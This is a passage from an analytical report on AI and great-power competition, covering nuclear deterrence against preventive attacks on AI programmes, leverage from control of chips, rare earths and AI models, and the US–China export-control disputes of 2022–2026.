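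Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works, including MAIM, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies won't carry over. In this case, the comparison shows that MAIM lacks the certain and terrible retaliation that is the most important part of nuclear deterrence. MAIM identifies a real temptation to sabotage a rival, but it gives much less reason to expect that temptation to keep the peace.

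### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The case for a preventive attack depends on the belief that falling behind in AI would be fatal. For a country with nuclear weapons, falling behind could be fatal only if AI took away its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the contrast formally. Let *π* be the probability that a nuclear first strike destroys all of the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of launching it. The attack is worth making only if the prize, *V*, is at least

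*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

With a launch cost of 10 and damage of 1,000 if the strike fails, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed needs a prize worth about 122. The prize must be worth 1,020 if the chance of success is 50%, and 9,100 if it is 10%. Weapons that can survive an attack make a strike less likely to succeed, so waiting becomes the better choice. In this model, the race for AGI offers no such reason to wait, because the winner dominates the loser in every field and the loser cannot strike back. Waiting is also unsafe because the loser suffers too if the winner loses control of its AI.

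Fearon disputes this assumption in his chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In 1900 such a state would have needed a great-power ally to be as secure. Fearon says that nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, which go to the side willing to run the greater risk. A state made enormously rich by AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

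Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike reliable, largely because such a strike is so complex. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and small chances of failure add up. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 50 hidden launchers, independently, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying them all. The target can also keep making a strike harder. Fearon mentions submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of ordinary anti-submarine forces, and bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

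Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment said in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that they think nuclear-armed submarines will stay very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender can fill the sea with decoys, such as loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be catastrophic for an attacker.

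Missile launchers that travel by road are more exposed. The United States probably has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in large amounts of data. Winter-Levy thinks it could shrink the area to search by orders of magnitude. But the defender has cheap remedies, including nets over roads, dummy vehicles, and launchers that drive faster.

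The most plausible danger may be a cyberattack on the networks that carry a leader's order to the missile crews. Fearon suggests isolating these networks more rigorously and using printed code tables. The attacker would also risk its own cities by relying on malware it had never tried on the real target.

All of these remedies take time, which is the best reason to doubt Fearon. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up military science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could repair them. Winter-Levy accepts that this could open "windows of vulnerability", perhaps without the victim knowing, since outsiders can't see a rival getting better at analysing existing satellite pictures. But nets and decoys don't take a decade, and a leader who saw such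 a window would still have to trust an untested system with the country's survival. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

Fearon therefore seems right about the long run and probably right about the short run too. If so, nuclear weapons weaken the commitment problem in two ways. They make attacking a rival much more harmful to the attacker, as in the last row of the table, and they limit how much a state can lose by falling behind. If a country can still destroy its rival's cities, its bargaining position has not fallen from 50% to 20%, however far behind its AI is.

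### What leaders believe

Fearon's argument prevents war only if governments accept it. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe and expect about AI, whether or not they are right. A rumoured breakthrough might provoke an attack even if it doesn't exist, while a real one won't if nobody suspects it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders thinking the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in AI.

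He can also imagine Chinese leaders staying calm. They may be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy or steal the results, in which case attacking the laboratories would be self-defeating. This would fit China's emphasis on spreading AI through its economy. Or they may doubt that Washington could control a powerful system built by a private company. Either possibility would remove China's main reason for a preventive attack.

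Mueller divides the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats and reassurance. These methods conflict. A state that hides and fortifies its data centres is harder to attack, but it looks as though it is preparing to dominate. One that leaves them exposed, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, may reassure its rival or tempt it to attack. Threatening to destroy the attacker's AI programme in return is a weak deterrent, because a state that is losing the race would welcome the destruction of both programmes. A threat of wider retaliation is a stronger deterrent, but the rival may not believe it.

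He expects nuclear and conventional forces to deter any large missile attack on AI sites. But a small attack, below some uncertain threshold, would carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, and a secret one might carry little risk of any retaliation. Such attacks would probably do less damage, but they could start a larger war by accident or miscalculation. The most attractive defences are those that don't threaten other states, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks.

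Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AGI will help its armed forces. This would be sensible and take few resources, but he doubts that Washington can manage it, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to promise as much as possible. The White House has hardly tried, judging by its talk of "global AI dominance". A Chinese official who took such statements literally would see more reason to consider an attack than the evidence on nuclear deterrence justifies.

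### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of the race, which also bears on preventive attack. Kreps expects an ambiguous wait of 15 to 30 years before AGI, and she fears that wait more than AGI itself. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similarly uncertain period from 1945 to 1962, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes that AGI will eventually help rivals predict each other's reactions, for example to a blockade, so that fewer crises start by mistake. Her argument assumes that governments and companies can observe each other's progress moderately well through published test results or visible computing power.

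Brundage wrote that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. He thinks the pace creates the danger. The nuclear powers had years to develop the idea of mutual destruction, open channels between their armed forces and get used to one another, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might then feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and do great harm before anyone can intervene.

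Kreps and Brundage worry about different causes of war. Kreps's argument is about private information, which openness would help with. Brundage's fear of a first strike is closer to the commitment problem, which openness can't help much with, because the declining state in the worked example attacks precisely because it already knows what is coming.

A slower decline does help in the example. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 50% to 20%, but by ten points a year over three years, with each side again losing 10 in a war. War in the first year is worth 240 to the declining state, as before. By the second year it is worth only 150, so the rising state can keep the peace by handing over 90 in the first year, which it can do. The transfer needed to keep the peace then drops to 70 in the second year and 50 in the third, and the declining state never gains by attacking.

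## When does control of infrastructure give a state leverage?

Control of chips, cables or cloud computing gives a state leverage over a rival only while the rival can't get them elsewhere, and only if a cutoff would hurt the rival more than the state imposing it. Using this leverage also tends to reduce it. A great power can cut off supplies even to a nuclear-armed rival it dares not attack. The Strategist's *Bookshelf*, a review of Edward Fishman's book on economic warfare, notes that nuclear weapons make economic pressure more attractive by making war so dangerous.

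### Unequal trade

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both countries gain from trade, so both would lose something if it stopped. If one would lose much more, the other can demand favours for letting the trade continue.

Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, but these make up only 2% of the neighbour's imports. Ending the trade would be a crisis for the small country and a nuisance for the large one. The large country may not even need to threaten this, because the small country's exporters will press their own government to stay on good terms. Hirschman called this the influence effect.

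Albert Hirschman distinguished the influence effect of trade from the supply effect, in which a state uses trade to make itself stronger, for example by stockpiling scarce materials and buying from partners it trusts. Barry Eichengreen, in an essay for interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect in today's stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make semiconductors at home. A country that does this well also weakens its suppliers' influence over it.

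A large economy does not guarantee influence. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes work by the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu, who measured how much pressure each country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They compared how much two countries depend on imports from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They found that China had outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States had less than the size of its economy would suggest. But a measure based on imports can miss the leverage a state gets from running a network that everyone else uses, and much of America's leverage comes from such networks.

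### Controlling a hub

Chokepoints used to be mainly narrow sea passages, such as the Strait of Hormuz. Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* argues that globalisation has created many more by concentrating production, infrastructure and data in a few places. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how this happens in networks. New members tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections, because they can reach everyone else through it. A few points therefore become hubs, often without anyone planning it.

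Their main example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s, a New York bank was developing its own messaging system, and its competitors feared becoming dependent on it. Some of them built a shared system instead, which became a much larger potential chokepoint than the one they had avoided. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions.

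Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or it can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. The second name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else. Watching is valuable to a state under anarchy because it reduces uncertainty about other states' intentions, and Mearsheimer's argument depends on that uncertainty.

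To gather information through a hub or cut other countries off from it, a state needs authority over the hub and laws and agencies capable of using that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union could direct it only when all the member states agreed on formal sanctions. The US National Security Agency could collect internet data from American technology companies and from the places where undersea cables come ashore, which Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, called "a home game for us". But the United States lacked the institutions to make internet companies cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

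AI companies can be hubs both for gathering information and for cutting off access. A company that runs a model for its customers can see what they use it for, as Anthropic did with the Chinese hackers, and its government may be able to demand that information. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June 2026 order against Anthropic as the closing of a chokepoint. According to the legal commentators they cite, it was the first time export controls had applied to the use of a running model rather than to shipments of chips or transfers of a model's parameters. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic wherever its models ran.

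Washington has therefore shown that it can cut off users of American AI models, which Farrell and Newman thought it could not do to users of the internet. It can also restore access selectively. Two weeks after the order, it exempted certain trusted partners for one of the two models. It cannot cut off access to an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

### Three kinds of strategic asset

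Governments call many things strategic, often with little thought about what the word means. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula:

*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance is how much the asset adds to wealth or military strength. Externality is the benefit or risk that private firms and individual branches of the armed forces ignore because it falls on someone else. Nationalization is how far that benefit or risk falls on one country and not on its rivals. The formula multiplies these three factors, so an asset that scores near zero on one of them isn't strategic, however high its other scores. Infantry need machine guns, for example, but nearly any state can make or buy them, so they need no special attention from national leaders.

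Ding and Dafoe sort strategic assets into three kinds:

- **Cumulative** assets are hard for newcomers to produce because the leaders' experience and scale keep adding to their advantage. China's makers of aircraft engines still lag behind the best despite government support.
- **Infrastructure** assets benefit a whole economy or military, so whoever pays for them gets only part of the gain. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but told the air force nothing about it. When British bombers came two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them.
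- **Dependency** assets have few suppliers and few substitutes, so an adversary may be able to cut them off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and the British navy could block the shipments.

"Infrastructure" has a narrower meaning here than in "critical infrastructure", which can include assets from all three categories. Ding and Dafoe put chips in all three categories and early electricity in the second. They think AI also belongs mainly in the second, though it has features of the others. The table applies their definitions to the situation in 2026.

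| | Cumulative | Infrastructure | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips** | Strong: few firms have the money and experience to make the best ones | Strong: better chips improve computers, machine tools and weapons | Strong: buyers have few alternatives |
| **Power supply** | Fairly weak: many countries can build power stations | Strong: almost every industry needs electricity | Weak with domestic fuel and equipment, stronger with imports from a few suppliers |
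| **AI models** | Mixed: leaders have more compute and experience, but followers can copy much of their work | Strong: they have uses in most industries | Strong for foreign users of closed models, weak for open-weight models they already hold |

Only the items in the last column give a state direct leverage over a rival. A state can be far ahead in something important without being able to cut a rival off from it. China's abundant electricity, for example, may make it stronger, but Beijing can't threaten to withhold that electricity from the United States, which doesn't buy it.

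An asset's strategic qualities can also conflict. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for the machines that make chips. Refusing to sell them to China would exploit its dependence, but it would also cost the American firms revenue they needed to stay ahead, and their European and Japanese competitors could take the lost sales. Winston Churchill faced a similar choice over whether to convert the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had its own coal and would have to import oil from distant countries.

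### The conditions for leverage

A cutoff gives a state leverage only if supply is concentrated. Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs (2026) that a state needs a near-monopoly and that even market leadership isn't enough. Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market, China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions involve the dollar. By contrast, Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has too many sellers for any one state to control it from a single point.

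Figures for a whole industry can obscure which products have concentrated supply. In 1986 the American government declared all machine tools strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe point out that ordinary machine tools were already available from new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, and that the limits then held back those suppliers' growth. The United States depended much more on Japan for a few specialised products, such as machines for grinding ceramics.

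The target must also be unable to replace the supply quickly. If a seller with 90% of a market withdraws and the remaining sellers triple their output within a year, they will meet 30% of the old demand, which may be enough for the target's most urgent needs. In the First World War, Germany replaced some of its lost nitrates with synthetic nitrogen compounds, without which it might have lost much sooner.

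Control of a supply can give a state leverage even when substitutes exist, if the buyer can't switch to them before its existing supply runs out. In 1988 an American clothing company called Avtex announced that it was closing. It turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre used in American missiles and rockets. Other fibres could have done the job, but approving them would have taken longer than the existing supply would last, so officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open. No foreign government was involved, but one that controlled Avtex would have had leverage over the Pentagon.

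A government also needs legal control over the firms involved, since private companies own most of this infrastructure. This control can extend far beyond the country's borders. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some that may have had no presence in America. The threat of these penalties worked largely because of America's importance to the global financial network.

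Finally, the sender should lose less from the cutoff than the target does. Suppose the target loses 10 a month and the sender loses 4 a month until the target finds a replacement, and the sender demands a concession worth 150 to each.

| Months until the target replaces the supply | Target's total loss | Sender's total loss | Does the target do better to concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 240 | 96 | Yes |
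| 15 | 150 | 60 | Makes no difference |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | No |

If the target must wait 24 months for replacement supplies, it would rather give up 150 than lose 240. If stockpiles and new plants cut the wait to six months, it would lose only 60, so it would refuse the sender's demand. The sender could have 90% of the market in both cases, so market share alone is a poor guide to leverage.

The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the loss. Before the Second World War, Japan got 80% of its oil from the United States, so the American embargo of 1941 was devastating. Few great powers have had more leverage over another. But Washington wanted Japan to give up its conquests in China, and Japanese leaders went to war instead.

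The target also has to believe that conceding will end the demands. If it expects a second demand of the same size, it will lose 300 in total by giving in, so it does better to accept the loss of 240 and find a new supplier. This is the commitment problem again, because the sender can't bind itself not to repeat the threat. A state known for making new demands may therefore get less from the same chokepoint than one that keeps its bargains.

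### Why using leverage erodes it

The same example shows why targets often prepare only after a cutoff. If the threat comes, an unprepared target concedes and loses 150, while a prepared one refuses and loses at most 60, so preparation saves at least 90. If the stockpiles and plants cost 30, they are worth buying whenever the chance of a threat is above one in three. A government that puts the chance at 10% will probably not buy them, but a first cutoff might raise its estimate to 50%.

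Companies are likely to prepare too little for a supply cutoff, because each would suffer only a small part of the national loss. This is the externality in Ding and Dafoe's formula, and it explains why governments pay for stockpiles and factories that private firms would consider wasteful.

Sometimes the possibility of a cutoff is enough to give a state leverage. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Before the First World War, Britain similarly controlled the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless.

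How fast leverage erodes depends on what the target has to replace. Software is the easiest to replace because people can copy it. American limits on exporting strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000, after the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code. A factory takes years and a lot of money, but a determined state can build one without anyone else's agreement. A financial network may be the hardest to replace because a new one is of little use until many banks move to it together.

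In 2014, after Western politicians had discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". The dollar's share of currency trading in 2026 suggests that its position is still fairly strong. The Strategist's review adds that China has promoted the yuan as an alternative, but that people can't freely convert it. Farrell and Newman think America's European allies are the greater danger to its leverage, because they already control some of the hubs and could credibly build others.

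Using up leverage can still make sense if a state needs it only for a short time. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter, 2025), Henry Farrell thinks the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips partly because some officials were betting that AGI was close. If the United States reached AGI first, and AGI then sped up every other technology, it would hardly matter that China had learned to do without American chips. If AGI took much longer, the United States would have used up its leverage for a temporary delay.

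Farrell doubted that AGI was near. AI has advanced very quickly since then, but it has not yet given the United States a decisive, lasting advantage.

### Does dependence restrain states or endanger them?

Realists regard dependence as dangerous because no authority can make a supplier keep supplying. They think a prudent state makes essential goods at home even when imports are cheaper. Liberal scholars answer that dependence is usually mutual. Farrell and Newman cite Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who argued that global networks have several possible hubs and that inequalities in them should shrink as others fill the gaps. Nye also thought that entangled economies would discourage cyberattacks, since an attacker would also damage itself.

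Adding retaliation to the example shows that the liberals have a point. Suppose the target can withhold something else, so that the sender loses 8 more a month and the target loses 3 more. The target now loses 13 a month in total and the sender 12. Over 24 months the sender would lose 288 to win a concession worth 150, so it has good reason not to start the dispute, and the target has good reason to doubt its threats.

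But this restraint lasts only while neither side can quickly replace what the other withholds. If the sender can do so within three months, retaliation costs it only 24 and its total loss falls to 120, so the threat is worth making again. Each side therefore has a reason to escape its own dependence while keeping the other dependent. This creates a security dilemma, because a state that builds factories only to protect itself also becomes freer to threaten its rival, and the rival can't easily tell which it intends.

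Farrell and Newman's account of the direction of change is more accurate than Keohane and Nye's, at least for finance and the internet, where traffic became more concentrated in a few hubs as the networks grew. Farrell and Newman don't expect this concentration to last forever, because members will leave a network once the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits.

In realist theory, a state can also have a reason to cut off a rival that will never concede. In the first row of the table, the target loses 240 and the sender 96, so the sender gains in relative power even if the target refuses every demand. A state that cared only about relative power would cut off any trade that its rival needed more. The United States and China traded heavily for decades, so their governments clearly cared about other things too. But a cutoff meant to weaken a rival, rather than to change its policy, can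 succeed without any concession if the benefit of delaying the rival outweighs the harm to the sender from lost sales and the rival's eventual independence.

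## What happened when the United States and China cut off each other's supplies?

Between 2022 and 2026 the United States kept its best AI chips out of China, and China restricted minerals and magnets that foreign factories could hardly get anywhere else. The chip controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power than they could otherwise have bought, although they have found some ways around the controls. China's controls worked faster, stopping some car factories within weeks, and within about seven months Washington had suspended one of its new export rules. Since then both governments have held back some of their most sweeping measures and kept most of the older ones.

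### The first moves

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security updated these rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023 sellers also needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau had to confirm in May 2026 that this still applied, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

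China responded mostly by restricting mineral exports. In a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon*, Teer (2026) counts Chinese controls on gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials between 2023 and 2026. Most of these controls followed new American tariffs or technology restrictions. In December 2024, for example, the United States revised its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and in the same month China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chip factories and arms makers use all three.

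The Biden administration then tried to control where chips went in the rest of the world. In January 2025 the bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers, and controlled exports of the parameters of some closed models. The rule would have made it harder for chips to reach China through a third country, but it also meant telling friendly governments that they were in the second tier.

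On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Companies would have had to start complying two days later, according to dates given by GAO, Congress's auditor. The administration said the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them, Kharon reported. The bureau sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). What Chinese companies could do with American chips in other countries therefore remained partly unsettled for eighteen months.

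### China uses its rare earths

By then China had made a much stronger move. On 4 April 2025 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) also covered their alloys and compounds, and magnets that contain some of them. The requirement took effect the day it was announced, so buyers had no time to stock up.

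Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the Earth's crust but hard to separate because they are chemically similar. About 95% of world spending on them goes on permanent magnets, which makers of cars, weapons and data centres need. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy supply, has measured China's share of this business and how far other countries are from replacing it. Its figures cover the four rare earths that matter most for magnets.

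| Stage | China's share of world output, 2024 | Share of 2035 demand outside China that existing suppliers elsewhere could meet, with planned expansions | Further expansion needed to meet all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | About 50% | Twofold |
| Refining | 91% | About 25% | Fourfold |
| Magnets | 94% | Well below 20% | Sixfold |

China controls more of rare earth magnet production than of mining. Its lead in magnets is fairly recent, as it made only about half of the world's supply of the main type in 2005. A country that opens a mine but has no refinery still has to send its ore elsewhere for refining, usually to a Chinese company.

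Exports of the seven metals and magnets containing them fell sharply in April and May 2025. Car makers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or shut plants for a time. Teer reports that China restricted supplies to almost every country, not just the United States, and that Western governments were entirely unprepared. Beijing later granted licences and exports recovered, though magnets made outside China stayed much more expensive.

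The second round began on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to their subsidiaries and affiliates, so that they covered many more Chinese firms. Ten days later China announced controls that went far beyond those of April. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry presented them partly as a response to the American rule.

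The October controls added five more rare earths, along with batteries and industrial diamonds, but the biggest change was that they applied to goods made outside China. Under the main notice, which Georgetown's CSET translated in *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export a listed product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. For example, a German firm selling a listed $1,000 component to a South Korean customer would have to apply if the component contained at least $1 of Chinese rare earths. The firm would also have to apply if the component used Chinese rare earths and Chinese processing technology. Beijing would in principle refuse exports to foreign militaries.

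China's October export rules on foreign-made rare earth products copied an American practice. Washington has long claimed authority over foreign goods that contain enough American parts or depend on American technology, and it uses this authority to stop companies in other countries from making advanced chips for China. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the October rules as the first Chinese controls of this kind on rare earth products made abroad.

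### The Busan truce

The rules on foreign goods were suspended before they could have any effect. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and on 7 November China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The United States suspended its rule on affiliates, which had lasted six weeks, from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, by a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

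The two governments disagreed about what else China had promised. The White House said that China would issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, and that this amounted to removing every control it had imposed since 2023. Teer points out that China never said so publicly. China kept the April 2025 licences and its older controls, approved far fewer general licences than the White House's claim suggested, and held exports of most of these materials below normal through the first half of 2026. The United States also kept its main controls on chips.

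The truce mostly removed the newest measures, and for a year both sides gave up the option of escalating much further. But an American car maker still needed a Chinese licence for certain magnets, and a Chinese AI company still couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips.

### Selling chips to China again

In December 2025 Trump cleared the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) directed officials to review license applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

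The conditions for selling chips to China, published in the Federal Register, limited shipments of a chip to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The limit would therefore stop growing once American customers moved on to newer chips. Sellers had to show that Chinese orders would not take factory capacity away from American ones, and buyers had to check that nobody unauthorised was using the chips remotely. Nvidia also had to send the chips through the United States, so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

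For months, hardly any H200 chips were shipped to China, although the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). American caution was only part of the reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, noted that the sales faced scrutiny in Beijing as well as in Washington.

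Nvidia's sales of licensed chips from the H200's family to China then picked up, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026. That day it also announced that it was no longer shipping them and had left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The quarter's legal sales were nearly as large as the roughly $3 billion of chips that the gap in Malaysian trade records, described earlier, suggested had been smuggled over two years.

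Five days before that announcement, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. His departure matters to export policy because he was the most prominent advocate of selling to China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes how carefully he cultivated the governments in Washington and Beijing. After he left, Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls and national security. The government was about to tighten the rules anyway, so his resignation alone does not explain the change.

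### The rule on rented chips

American rules had mainly controlled where chips went and who bought them. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia and use it over the internet. Megaspeed's business included renting chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, complained that export controls on physical goods did not cover such rentals, and the House of Representatives passed his bill to change that.

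The bureau published its own rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

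A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. That is enough for a decent business, but far fewer than companies use to train frontier models.

The bureau seems to have thought about the obvious ways around it:

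- A Chinese company can't use a subsidiary in Singapore, because what counts is where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.
- A data centre company can't put 500 chips at each of two sites and rent out both, because linked sites count as one.
- It can't buy chips for a Malaysian bank and later rent them to a Chinese laboratory, because the rule also covers a change of use.
- It can't hide the chips inside foreign-made servers either. For most American controls a small enough share of American parts doesn't count, but here any share does.

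Some gaps remain. A Chinese company could presumably rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected suppliers. That would be enough to run models, but not to train a very large one, because training requires the chips to work closely together. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows, so a buyer could try to avoid it by using a front company to deceive the exporter.

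A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports, so Amazon can go on building in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm can. Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The rule also formally scrapped most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model parameters, though the June 2026 order had already shown that Washington could restrict models by other means.

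Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It is therefore too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, Chinese pressure had kept a loophole open.

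China had meanwhile extended the truce briefly, announcing on 9 November that the October 2025 controls would stay suspended until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The same day, it postponed a 24% tariff on American goods for two months but kept a 10% tariff in place. In the tariff announcement, which appears in Xinhua's *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施* (2026), officials warned that they would respond if Washington replaced the tariffs its courts had struck down.

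On 24 November, five days after the new American rule, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January 2027. It kept a separate ban on selling such goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Did the chip controls work?

The US export controls were meant to keep China from getting the compute to build frontier models, and there is fairly good evidence that they limited its compute. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, so weaker chips alone reduced its compute by nearly half compared with what it might have had. As an estimate of the controls' effect, this could be too high, because some Chinese companies would have bought Chinese chips anyway, or too low, because others would have bought more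 chips as well as better ones.

China has been slower to replace American chips than critics of the export controls feared. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei makes only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia and could fall further behind. China has the electricity, the engineers and a government determined to succeed, so it's hard to explain such a small output without the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory.

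The effect on models is weaker and harder to measure. With a tenth of the world's compute, Chinese laboratories have built models that nearly match American ones on general tests. Compute may matter more for the hardest tasks, such as the browser attacks that Kimi K3 could not complete, though it may have failed for other reasons.

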